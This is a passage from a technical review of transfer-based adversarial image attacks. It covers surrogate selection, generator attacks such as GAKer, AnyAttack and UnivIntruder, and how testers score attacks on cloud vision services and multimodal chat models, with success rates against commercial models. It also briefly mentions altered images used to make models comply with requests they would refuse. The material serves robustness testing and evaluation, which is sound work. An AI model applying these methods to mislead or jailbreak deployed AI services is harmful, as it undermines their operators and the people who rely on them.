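Adversarial training can produce a similar mismatch between surrogate and tested system. Djilani and colleagues count at least ten theories of transfer and report that the studies behind five of them tested no defended model. They therefore ran 13 black-box attacks against classifiers with and without adversarial training, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% against an undefended classifier to 2.17% against a defence from 2020. When they raised the budget to 16, only three attacks fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more than 20% of the time, and all three query the tested model.

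Part of this resistance came from the surrogates' ordinary training. Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with adversarially trained, or robust, surrogates. For attacks that use a single surrogate, they kept the architecture the same, which makes the comparison fair. The Ghost Networks attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 49.36% of images with the ordinary surrogate and 17.95% with the robust one. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust classifiers in the study, the robust surrogate worked better, fooling it on 8.16% of images compared with 0.53% for the ordinary one.

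Averaged over all attacks, ordinary surrogates did about 35 points better than robust ones against the ordinary classifier, while robust surrogates did about 6 points better against the robust classifiers. Two of these attacks also use queries, so the Ghost Networks figures are clearer evidence for transfer alone. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of robust classifiers were also closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures differed greatly.

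This limits the advice to pick a smooth surrogate. Adversarial training smooths a model's loss, yet attacks made with the strongly robust surrogates transferred poorly to the ordinary classifier. Djilani and colleagues studied only strong defences and regard research on mild adversarial training as complementary to theirs, so mild smoothing may still help.

One defended system in the study blended a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard for resistance to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but did worse against several transfer attacks than models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect this was because its ordinary classifier resembled the attackers' ordinary surrogates.

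A tester who uses only ordinary surrogates could thus see a success rate of half a percent and conclude that a product is nearly immune, when attacks built on a robust surrogate of the same architecture would have fooled it about fifteen times as often. Outsiders rarely know how a vendor trained its model, and adding one robust surrogate takes little extra work. It is less clear whether the same holds for multimodal models, because the study did not cover models such as CLIP.

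### Choosing surrogates by measured similarity

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose more generally that an organisation should test its model with both similar and dissimilar surrogates. Similar surrogates are the most likely to produce images that transfer, while dissimilar ones may expose weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

They measure similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same inputs. The tester feeds a set of pictures to both networks and records their activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. For each network, the tester then tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of pictures. If K is the table for the surrogate and L the table for the tested system, then

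CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two tables depend on each other. The result lies between 0 and 1. Two networks that treat the same pictures as alike score close to 1, even if their individual activations look nothing like each other.

The rule requires more than two surrogates, including at least one with a CKA of about 0.55 or more and at least one with about 0.35 or less. Cox and Bunzel suggest that five or more surrogates may give better coverage. They base the thresholds on an earlier finding that most convolutional architectures score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, with a median of about 0.45. Few pairs therefore score much above 0.55 or much below 0.35, and Cox and Bunzel advise organisations to adjust the thresholds through their own experiments.

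Cox and Bunzel settle for a sample of surrogates because they consider full coverage infeasible. It would require finding every region where the errors of some possible surrogate overlap with those of the tested system. In support, they cite the about 25 dimensions that Tramèr and colleagues found, the difficulty of evaluating Demontis and colleagues' three quantities for every model, and a proof that a problem about outliers in data is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. But the 25 dimensions come from fully connected networks, and the figure for convolutional networks, the kind that Cox and Bunzel discuss, was about two. The proof concerns a different problem. Full coverage is infeasible even without these arguments, because nobody can list all the surrogates that an attacker might train.

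The paper reports no experiment to test this proposal, and it mentions regression-based estimates of risk without specifying the regression. It cites earlier work in which CKA scores helped to estimate the success of black-box attacks. It does not check whether surrogates chosen by these thresholds find more flaws than the same number chosen at random, which would be the most useful comparison for a tester. The *RobustBlack* results give the idea some indirect support, because they show that the best type of surrogate depends on the tested system.

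The rule compares each surrogate with the tested system but not with the other surrogates. Two surrogates that both score 0.3 could be near copies of each other, in which case the tester would search the same region twice.

Outside testers cannot use CKA to compare a surrogate with a commercial service, because CKA requires the tested system's activations and the service returns only labels or text. The method suits the organisations Cox and Bunzel write for, which check their own models before release, and it would also suit an auditor with full access. Cox and Bunzel hope that future measures will use a model's architecture instead of its activations, but vendors often keep the architecture secret too. Outsiders can still compute CKA among the surrogates they hold and drop the near duplicates. Some variety is advisable in any case, since Mao and colleagues found that no surrogate architecture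 dominated across the cloud services they attacked.

### Knowledge that an outsider would not have

Most published experiments use a surrogate that matches the tested system more closely than any an outsider could expect to find. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 attacks from the literature, most of which were tested on models that shared both training data and class labels with the surrogate.

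To see how much this helps an attacker, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google. They used part of this collection to train surrogates with short lists of classes, trained a network to generate perturbations against those surrogates, and tried the perturbations on standard ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet itself. The table gives the resulting drop in the tested models' accuracy, in percentage points. (The paper gives the size of the longer list as both 24 and 25.)

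| Surrogates | Own data, 14 classes | Own data, 24 or 25 classes | ImageNet data, all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Shared data and labels added 4 to 11 points to the better of the two independent results. Earlier studies therefore probably overstate what an outsider can do, but attacks also transfer without shared data, since the independent surrogates still cut accuracy by 40 points or more. The data and the class list changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is also small, with perturbations for only six classes, and the researchers chose most of their classes from ImageNet's list, so some knowledge of the labels remained.

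Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, had already varied the two kinds of overlap separately. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on four collections of small images, controlling what share of the classes and training images each pair had in common. They then attacked one network, submitted the altered images to the other and recorded the drop in accuracy. The table shows how that drop correlated with each kind of overlap. A value near 1 means that more overlap went with a larger drop, and a negative value means that it went with a smaller one.

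| Image collection | Shared training data | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Shared training data clearly helped the attacker on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the two datasets with more classes. The effect of shared classes follows no pattern a tester could rely on, and Richards and colleagues say they cannot explain it. Results on these two datasets also varied more between runs when the networks had few classes in common, so a test with a single surrogate may succeed or fail largely by luck.

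When the surrogate and target were both adversarially trained and shared few classes, the target did worse under attack than it would have without the defence, by up to 5.9 percentage points on Mini-ImageNet. *RobustBlack* found that attacks on defended models worked best when the surrogate was robust, as it was here.

Testers usually don't know the exact class list of a commercial product. Richards and colleagues note that for many of its models, Clarifai's documentation gave only a minimum number of classes. Their remedy is a masked attack. At each step, it computes the perturbation 100 times, hiding a different random selection of the surrogate's class outputs each time, and averages the results so that the image cannot depend on any one class. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared classes made almost no difference to this attack's success, which fell as the amount of shared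 data fell. A tester could therefore train two networks with few classes and no pictures in common, run the masked attack from one to the other, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the attack would achieve against a model with more overlap.

This bound held in the experiments but is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. The experiments used ε = 0.3, which is about 77 of 255 levels on the usual 0-to-1 scale and nearly five times the budget of 16. The two networks in each pair always had the same architecture, so the bound may be too optimistic for a tester whose surrogate also differs from the product in architecture.

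## Generators that aim at any target class

A tester who wants to try hundreds of target classes can train a generator, a neural network that takes a source image and a target and produces the adversarial example in a single pass. Early generators each handled one target class. Later ones cover a fixed list of classes, and the most recent accept any picture as the target, including pictures of classes not used in their training. Attacks succeed much less often for those new classes, and the published averages make the drop look smaller than it is.

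### Training once instead of optimising every image

An iterative attack starts from scratch with each image and searches for one perturbation that lowers the surrogate's loss. A generator G with parameters θ does this work during training:

minimise over θ the average of L(F(x + G(x, t)), t) over many source images x and target classes t, subject to ‖G(x, t)‖∞ ≤ ε

The surrogate F stays fixed during training. At each step, the generator perturbs a batch of photographs, F classifies the results, and the gradient of the loss updates the generator's parameters θ instead of the pixels.

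Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, found that a trained generator took about 15 milliseconds per image, while a 300-step iterative attack took 3.9 seconds. But training GAKer, the generator that Sun and colleagues built, took 132 hours on one graphics card. In that time the iterative attack could make roughly 120,000 images, ignoring differences in hardware. A generator therefore saves computation only in very large tests, or when somebody else has already trained it.

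Generators also seemed to transfer better. The same parameters have to work on thousands of photographs, so the generator cannot rely on the details of any one of them. Yang and colleagues took the perturbations without the photographs, stretched them to the full 0 to 255 scale and showed them to classifiers not used in training. DenseNet-201 assigned the target class an average confidence of 0.46, Inception-v4 0.44 and ResNet-152 0.35. For perturbations from an iterative attack with momentum, the average confidence was below 0.01. The generator had learned to produce a pattern that other classifiers recognise as the target class even without a photograph.

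### One class, or a fixed list of classes

TTP, short for transferable targeted perturbations, uses a separate generator for each target class. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained each one on 50,000 photographs of all kinds and 1,300 of the target class. Their loss compares the surrogate's whole output for an adversarial image with its output for a real image of the target class. If p and q are the two lists of class probabilities, the main term is

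Σⱼ pⱼ · log(pⱼ/qⱼ) + Σⱼ qⱼ · log(qⱼ/pⱼ)

which is zero only if the lists agree on every class. A photograph of a fire engine, for example, may also receive some probability for "ambulance", and the generator learns to reproduce that as well. Two further terms apply the same comparison to rotated, cropped or recoloured source images and match the pattern of similarities within each batch.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 16, TTP had a success rate of 78% to 82% on four other classifiers, averaged over ten target classes. The best iterative attack in the comparison reached 12% to 19%. The ten classes came from an earlier paper and were probably a little easier than average, because TTP's success rate fell to 70% to 77% when Naseer and colleagues sampled 100 classes from across ImageNet. Covering all 1,000 classes would take 1,000 generators, which would need a year and a half of training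 on one graphics card at the 13.1 hours per generator that Sun and colleagues measured.

Yang and colleagues made the target class an input to the generator. In their hierarchical generative network (HGN), a small network turns the class label into a vector, which the generator attaches to the source image's features at every position. The perturbation is δ = ε · tanh(f), where f is the generator's raw output and ε is the budget. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation stays within the budget without clipping.

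One such generator, trained on Inception-v3 for eight target classes, averaged a 51.1% success rate on six other classifiers. Success declines as the number of target classes grows, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of a single network. They therefore divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes among 20 generators with 50 classes each. They made the classes in each group as different as possible, because similar classes interfered with one another in training. The 20 generators averaged 29.1% on target classes drawn from all 1,000, compared with 2.5% for the best iterative attack.

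That lead over iterative attacks has not lasted. In 2024, S4ST, an iterative method by Liu, Peng and colleagues, reached 83.0% from a ResNet-50 surrogate, although it was tested on different images and classifiers. The remaining argument for generators is that they are faster when attacking many images.

A third design, the Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA), also takes labels from a fixed list. Sun and colleagues summarise it as steering images towards regions where examples of the target class are dense. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (2024) finds points to aim at by screening each target class for "easy samples", images that the surrogate classifies with a low loss. It then minimises the squared distance between the surrogate's outputs for the adversarial image and for one of these samples. In its tests on CIFAR-10, aiming at easy samples gave better targeted transfer than aiming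 at random ones.

Neither HGN nor ESMA can target a class outside its list. Each label is only a position in that list, so a position that never occurred in training carries no information about what its class looks like.

### How GAKer takes a picture as its target

GAKer, the "Generalized Adversarial attacKER", takes a source image xₛ and, instead of a target label, a target image xₜ.

A feature extractor F turns the target image xₜ into a vector, F(xₜ). The extractor is the surrogate classifier without its final layer, and its parameters stay frozen. The generator is a UNet, a network that compresses an image step by step and then rebuilds it at full size. A small two-layer network transforms the target's vector, and another layer adjusts the vector's length to fit each block of the UNet, where it joins the features of the source image.

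The UNet outputs a complete image, G(xₛ, xₜ), which may differ from the source by more than the budget allows. Clipping brings it back:

x′ = min(xₛ + ε, max(G(xₛ, xₜ), xₛ − ε))

The extractor then processes the clipped image x′ and, separately, the perturbation x′ − xₛ. The training loss compares both with the target:

L = [1 − cos(F(x′), F(xₜ))] + α · [1 − cos(F(x′ − xₛ), F(xₜ))], with α = 0.5

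If the cosine is 0.8 for the adversarial image and 0.4 for the perturbation, the loss is 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.5. The first term is the same kind of feature alignment that iterative attacks use against multimodal models. The second rewards a perturbation that resembles the target by itself, a property Yang and colleagues had observed in their generators without training for it. The loss does not use class labels. The generator learns to transfer the features of any picture it is given, so it can also accept a picture of a class that was not in its training data.

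Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes with 325 images each. They picked the classes one at a time to make the average features of each class differ as much as possible. Compared with picking classes at random, this raised success on known classes by 16.52 points against ResNet-152, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Within each class, they used the images with the lowest classification loss, which are similar to ESMA's easy samples. Using more than 325 images per class slightly reduced success, possibly because the extra images were blurred or partly hidden.

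### Known and unknown classes

The main experiment treated the 200 training classes as known and ImageNet's other 800 as unknown, with ε = 16. Sun and colleagues made adversarial examples on one surrogate at a time and tested them on eight models, including the surrogate. Their published averages include this white-box result. The table excludes it and gives the mean targeted success rate, in per cent, over the other seven models.

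| Attack and type of class | ResNet-50 surrogate | VGG-19 surrogate | DenseNet-121 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU (iterative), known | 41.7 | 11.9 | 31.8 |
| HGN, known | 35.6 | 15.4 | 29.8 |
| ESMA, known | 56.5 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| GAKer, known | 53.3 | 16.0 | 44.9 |
| GAKer, unknown | 12.8 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

On known classes, GAKer loses little or nothing by accepting pictures rather than labels. It did slightly worse than ESMA with two surrogates and far better with a third, DenseNet-121. On ten classes that both had trained on, GAKer did better than TTP with the ResNet-50 surrogate (60.7% against 52.9%) but worse with DenseNet-121 (54.6% against 60.1%) and VGG-19 (15.8% against 28.2%).

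With ResNet-50 as the source model, the attack success rate on unknown classes ranged from 26.02% on VGG-19 to 1.44% on ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Inception-v3, CLIP and the transformer DeiT were all below 6%. The paper's text gives the VGG-19 result as 41.69%, but its table shows that this is the white-box result on ResNet-50. Even 1.44% is well above the rate for clean images, which was at most 0.05% on any model, so GAKer does transfer some content of unknown classes to other models.

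The abstract reports a gain of about 14 points over other generators on unknown classes. Without the white-box results, the gain is about 10 points. The comparison included only one other generator, HGN, which cannot represent an unseen class and never scored above 0.15%, so the gain is essentially GAKer's score.

"Unknown" means unknown to the generator. The ResNet-50 surrogate had learned all 1,000 classes; otherwise it could not have assigned 41.69% of the images to the unknown ones. The experiment therefore does not show how well GAKer would work on a class that the surrogate had not learned either. Outsiders often face this situation when they test a commercial service that has its own list of labels.

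The choice of target pictures also favoured the attack. According to the paper's appendix, Sun and colleagues used the training image with the lowest classification loss for each known class. For each unknown class, they took ten validation images with relatively low losses and drew one at random for each attack. They reason that a real attacker could also look for clear, unobstructed pictures. That is reasonable, but they ranked the pictures with a classifier trained to recognise the class, whereas an outsider would have to judge by eye. The 13% is a result for good target pictures, and an ordinary snapshot might do worse. The difference in selection may also explain part of the 40-point gap between known and unknown classes, since each known class had its single best picture and the known classes had been picked to be easy to tell apart.

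Success rates also varied widely among the unknown classes. According to the appendix, the rate exceeded 50% for most of them, while some were almost impossible to attack. These figures must come from the white-box test, because rates above 50% on more than half of the classes imply an overall mean above 25%, and the only other model with such a mean is VGG-19, by a single point. An average over 800 classes can hide many on which the attack rarely succeeds, which matters for any claim about a whole class space.

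Training on 500 classes raised white-box success on the other 500 somewhat, to 49.45%, but Sun and colleagues kept to 200 to limit training time. By their estimate, GAKer takes 1% of TTP's training time, HGN 3% and ESMA 5%, assuming that ImageNet's classes arrive in five batches of 200 and that HGN and ESMA are retrained for each batch. A tester who needs only 200 classes, and knows them in advance, would spend 74 hours training HGN, 136 training ESMA and 132 training GAKer. GAKer saves time only when new classes turn up after training, and for those its success rate is 13% instead of 53%.

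Older defences gave little or no protection against GAKer. With ResNet-50 as the source model, its success rate was 35.68% on known classes and 5.95% on unknown ones against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, compared with 34.27% and 5.85% against the ordinary version. The rates were lower against two versions of Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples made on other networks, at 29.60% and 4.10% for one and 23.66% and 3.38% for the other. Adversarial training can protect much better against a generator. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, training a ResNet-50 against perturbations of at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale reduced TTP's success rate to 0.56%.

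### Yes-or-no questions to multimodal models

GAKer's highest scores on unknown classes come from tests on two multimodal models, and they depend on an easier criterion for success. Sun and colleagues asked LLaVA and Qwen-VL, in three different wordings, whether the image contained an object of the target class, and counted "yes" as a success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Qwen-VL answered yes for 52.60% of the images and LLaVA for 56.45%. (The paper's text swaps these two figures.) This criterion is easier because the question names the target class and the model only has to answer yes, whereas a classifier has to rank that class above 999 others.

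The models also sometimes answer yes when the target class is absent. On clean images, Qwen-VL did so 8.15% of the time and LLaVA 7.02%. On HGN's images, which a classifier almost never assigned to the unknown class, they answered yes 12.50% and 13.85% of the time, respectively. Any perturbation may therefore produce a few extra yes answers, and a baseline of about 13% may be fairer than one of 7% or 8%, though GAKer's effect is large against either.

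The models often still reported the source object. Qwen-VL answered that it was absent for only 33.82% of the images, so it must have answered that both the source and target objects were present for at least 19% of the images. For LLaVA, the corresponding minimum is 33%. GAKer was not always the strongest attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, LLaVA answered that the target object was present for 46.80% of the images from the iterative SU attack, compared with 41.61% for GAKer.

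In March 2024, Sun and colleagues also tried several images on GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time. For an altered photograph of a horse, its output was that the image showed no horse but did show a totem pole, the target class. These are individual cases without a success rate.

### Any picture, or only a class name

AnyAttack goes further than GAKer by training without classes at all. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, used LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images from the web. A frozen CLIP encoder turns an image into a vector z, a decoder turns the vector into a perturbation, and the perturbation goes onto unrelated photographs. The encoder should then represent each altered photograph as if it were the original image. For a batch of n images, the loss is

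L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log [exp(zᵢ · zᵢ′ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ′ / τ)]

where zᵢ′ is the vector of the photograph that carries the perturbation for image i, and τ controls how strictly the loss separates similar images. Each perturbation must convey its own image better than the others in the batch do. Unlike GAKer's, the perturbation depends only on the target, so a tester can compute it once and add it to any number of photographs.

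After this pre-training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on smaller collections, using two more networks as surrogates. In a test of whether models would match adversarial images with descriptions of the target, AnyAttack scored 44.8% with the extra surrogates and 17.5% without them. The best competing attack scored 24.8%, so AnyAttack's lead in this test depended on the extra surrogates. Pre-training also mattered, since a decoder trained from scratch did much worse.

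On commercial models, AnyAttack succeeded for 31 of 100 target images on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38 on GPT-4o mini. The strongest competing attack succeeded for 5 and 28. An attack counted as successful if the model rated the target's description as at least partially relevant to the picture. Attacks that optimise each image separately have since done better on newer models. For example, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on six commercial models, but it was judged by a different criterion, so the comparison is approximate.

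UnivIntruder identifies the target class by name and needs no picture of it. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) optimise a single perturbation for each target class and add it unchanged to every photograph. They use a public CLIP model, a public collection of labelled images and the names of the other classes that the tested system might report. CLIP represents words and images in the same space, so the attack can compare the direction in which the perturbation shifts an image's vector with the direction from the source class's name to the target class's name. The loss has the same form as AnyAttack's, with the other class names as the competing alternatives.

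Using shifts instead of the vectors cancels peculiarities of the public images, such as a common blue tint. Leaving out the names of the other classes had a larger effect, lowering success on ImageNet classifiers by 50 to 60 percentage points in most cases. Without random image rotations, image shifts and masked patches during the optimisation, success fell to between 0.42% and 11.52%. The attacker does not need the exact label list, however. When Xu and colleagues replaced class names with loose paraphrases, success on ImageNet fell by at most five percentage points.

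UnivIntruder averaged 69.7% success on seven families of ImageNet classifiers, but at ε = 32, twice the generators' budget. On CIFAR-10, reducing the budget from 32 to 16 lowered success from 96.3% to 71.1%. Xu and colleagues used the generators' budget of ε = 16 on live services, with 100 photographs for each. Success ranged from 53% on Google's image search to 84% on Baidu's, and was 54% on GPT-4o and 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Looser scoring probably helps explain why these figures are so high at half the budget. Similar objects counted as hits for the search engines, and answers that named both the original object and the target also counted for the language models. GPT-4o named the target alone in 16% of cases.

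All the ImageNet and live-service figures are for one target class, "hen". Five other targets on CIFAR-10 had average success rates of 90% to 98%, but at ε = 32 and with only ten classes. The attack can in principle target anything that has a name. Where CLIP does not recognise the name, Xu and colleagues report success above 90% using four example images per class. Each class needs its own run of 5,000 optimisation steps, so covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 runs.

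AnyAttack and GAKer avoid that problem, and others can easily reuse them once they are trained. *VisInject* (2026) used AnyAttack's public weights without retraining and reports that altering each additional photograph takes essentially no resources. It also notes that AnyAttack, because its targets are pictures, has no built-in way to make a model produce a particular phrase. Testing whether an image can make a chatbot output a chosen web address, for example, requires a different kind of attack.

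## Running and scoring tests on deployed services

Suppose a tester has altered a photograph of a baseball until a surrogate model classifies it as a vase. The tester saves the picture as a file and uploads it to a cloud service that labels images. The service decodes the file, probably resizes the image, and may also compress or filter it, but the tester can't see these steps. The service then runs its model on the processed image and returns a list of labels, each with a confidence score. The tester must then decide whether that list counts as a successful attack, and different reasonable rules can lead to opposite verdicts.

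### From a list of labels to a verdict

Mao and colleagues show how Rekognition, Amazon's image service, labeled two unaltered pictures. For a baseball it returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). For a handwritten zero it returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", all above 96%. All of these labels are correct, but "Baseball" comes third and "zero" does not appear. A tester who compared only the top label with the correct class would record two errors before running any attack.

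The scores for the baseball add up to 257% because the labels are not mutually exclusive. In the surrogate classifiers, raising the probability of "vase" must lower the probability of some other class. A service like Rekognition can report both the vase and the baseball, so an image can meet the targeted condition without meeting the untargeted one.

To handle such responses, Mao and colleagues made a list M_c for each class c of the surrogate, containing the service's labels that they would accept for that class. They also set a confidence cut-off σ for each service. If the response P consists of pairs (l, s), each a label with its score, then class c matches the response when

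P contains a pair (l, s) with l in M_c and s > σ.

They count an adversarial example as misclassified if the service's output no longer matches its original class, and as matched if the output matches the class the surrogate assigned to it. The misclassification rate therefore measures untargeted success, and the matching rate measures targeted success.

The result depends heavily on the list of accepted labels and the cut-off. In an invented example, the service labels the altered baseball image "Sports" (62%), "Pottery" (55%) and "Baseball" (41%), and the tester accepts "Pottery" for the vase.

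| Labels accepted for the baseball | Cut-off | Misclassified? | Matched to the vase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Baseball" and "Sports" | 50% | no | yes |
| "Baseball" only | 50% | yes | yes |
| "Baseball" and "Sports" | 60% | no | no |
| "Baseball" only | 60% | yes | no |

Mao and colleagues accepted "sports" as a correct label for a baseball. They point out that a list with too many accepted labels lowers the misclassification rate and raises the matching rate, while a list with too few does the reverse. They compiled their lists from the services' responses to clean photographs, which could leave some lists too short. If a service called an altered baseball "Softball" but had never used that label for a clean one, the image would count as misclassified, although many people would accept the answer.

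They chose a cut-off that removed as many low-confidence labels as possible without greatly reducing accuracy on clean photographs. It was 50% for Amazon and Google but only 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. They argue that customers who filter labels would probably choose a cut-off in much the same way. A tester working for one customer can use the cut-off in that customer's software.

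### The 2022 study of four cloud services

Mao and colleagues applied this procedure to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. They took 200 photographs, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes, and altered each one under 180 settings, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. Of these settings, 162 used a ResNet as the surrogate and combined three network depths, training with or without a pre-trained starting point, three versions of the training data and nine attack algorithms. A second task tested gender classification on 200 photographs of faces, using only the Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu services because Google did not offer this function.

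The perturbation budget was a tenth of the full scale, or about 25 of 255 levels. The researchers could see mild noise in the pictures at that strength, and they describe the experiment as a stress test.

With ResNet surrogates, the average misclassification rate was 6.4% on Alibaba's service, 7.1% on Amazon's, 19.3% on Baidu's and 23.2% on Google's. The services ranked differently on matching rate, which was 2.9% for Baidu, 3.8% for Amazon, 9.7% for Alibaba and 10.0% for Google. Baidu's service thus looks weak against untargeted attacks but strong against targeted ones. Mao and colleagues advise against comparing the services on these figures, because the results depend on ten classes and on lists made by hand.

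The gender task has only two answers, so it needs no such lists, but the services' order still changed. Alibaba's service had the highest rate of misclassifying women as men (8.2%), while Baidu's had the highest rate of misclassifying men as women (11.7%). Amazon's had the lowest rate in both directions.

Which surrogate was better depended on the definition of success. Pre-training the surrogate lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points but raised the matching rate by 2.0. Mao and colleagues infer that similarity between the surrogate and the tested system is hard to define, since a more similar surrogate should raise both rates.

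These averages apply to an attacker who picks a setting at random. Differences between the services explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the choice of algorithm explained a further 24%. Single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones, but the iterative attacks lacked the random transformations that have since made such attacks much stronger. Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer version outperformed both shallower and deeper ones by about 8 points. Photographs that the surrogate misclassified even before the attack also produced more transferable examples.

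An experiment with random noise makes the misclassification rates harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by the full budget, redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until the surrogate misclassified the image, and then submitted the resulting images to the services. The table compares this noise with the averages above and with one of the strongest combinations in the study, a single-step attack using the 16-layer VGG as the surrogate. The figures for that combination are approximate because they are sums of the paper's regression coefficients.

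| Service | Average, ResNet surrogates | Single-step attack, VGG-16 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | about 45% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | about 42% | 36.7% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | about 30% | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | about 29% | 16.5% |

Noise made without gradients did far better than the average attack and came within 5 to 13 points of a strong one. The surrogate was used only to select the noise, which helped a little. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that a perturbation's overall length matters more than its largest single change, and this noise is as long as the budget allows. Another possible explanation is that strong noise of any sort hides the object. A service that loses the label "Baseball" under random noise has a weakness, but it would be inaccurate for a tester to call it a weakness to adversarial examples.

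A tester can separate the two by submitting every photograph in three versions: clean, with random noise of the same strength, and with the adversarial perturbation. The clean version is needed because the misclassification rate, as Mao and colleagues define it, includes photographs that the service would have misclassified anyway. They also show that the matching rates are above zero, but it would be better to compare those rates with how often the same labels appear for clean photographs. If "vase" and "baseball" share an accepted label such as "Object", some clean photographs of baseballs will match the vase too.

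Liu, Peng and colleagues later reported that their targeted attack S4ST transfers robustly to commercial image services at a budget of 16. Targeted tests have a scoring advantage because random noise can easily remove a correct label but should rarely produce the wrong label that the tester chose in advance.

### Descriptions in place of labels

Multimodal models return no labels or scores, so current studies of attacks on them mostly use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The tester asks the tested model to describe the adversarial image and, separately, the target image that the attack imitates. The tester then gives only the two descriptions to a judge model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rates their similarity from 0 to 1.

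Yuan and colleagues publish the instructions they gave the judge. A score of 1.0 means that the two texts have nearly identical meanings, and 0.8 to 0.9 means that they have the same subject and highly related descriptions. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 means that the subject is the same but details are missing, 0.3 to 0.5 that the texts are only related, and below 0.2 that they have nothing in common. Yuan and colleagues also tell the judge not to penalise extra information unless it contradicts the other text. A description that mentions both the original object and the target can therefore score highly, much as a cloud service can report a baseball and a vase together.

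The usual threshold for success is 0.5, on the border between "same subject" and "related". Jia, Qin and colleagues count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, but Yuan and colleagues do not. This difference could noticeably affect success rates, because a language model that rates texts may well give round scores such as 0.5 more often than others.

IAU-FOA succeeded on an average of 66.7% of 1,000 image pairs across the five newer commercial models that Jia, Qin and colleagues tested in August 2026. For each model, the table compares IAU-FOA with whichever did better, the second version of M-Attack or MPCAttack, which combines features from several kinds of surrogate model.

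| Tested model | IAU-FOA | Better rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

A tester using only the rival attacks would have judged the three OpenAI models 36 to 43 points more robust than Claude Opus 5. With IAU-FOA, the gap is 14 to 20 points.

A tester who uses too few surrogates can also underestimate a service's vulnerability. FRA-Attack, the method by Yuan and colleagues that matches the fastest-varying patch features, normally uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. On 100 image pairs, it succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 82% on Claude Opus 4.6. With a single encoder, those rates fell to 6% and 23%.

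Both studies test models only on describing pictures. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether their attack would work as well when a user asks specific questions about a picture or holds a longer conversation. Other researchers use altered images to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and they have to judge compliance instead of similarity.

### The same images at four thresholds

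In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues scored one set of FRA-Attack results at four thresholds. The images and the models' answers stayed the same, and only the score needed to count as a success changed.

| Tested model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
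| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Average | 85.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% | 6.8% |

The average ranges from 85% to 7% depending on the threshold, and each figure is defensible. A threshold of 0.3 accepts descriptions that are only related to the target image, which is weak evidence that a targeted attack succeeded. A threshold of 0.7 requires the model to get both the subject and the core meaning right.

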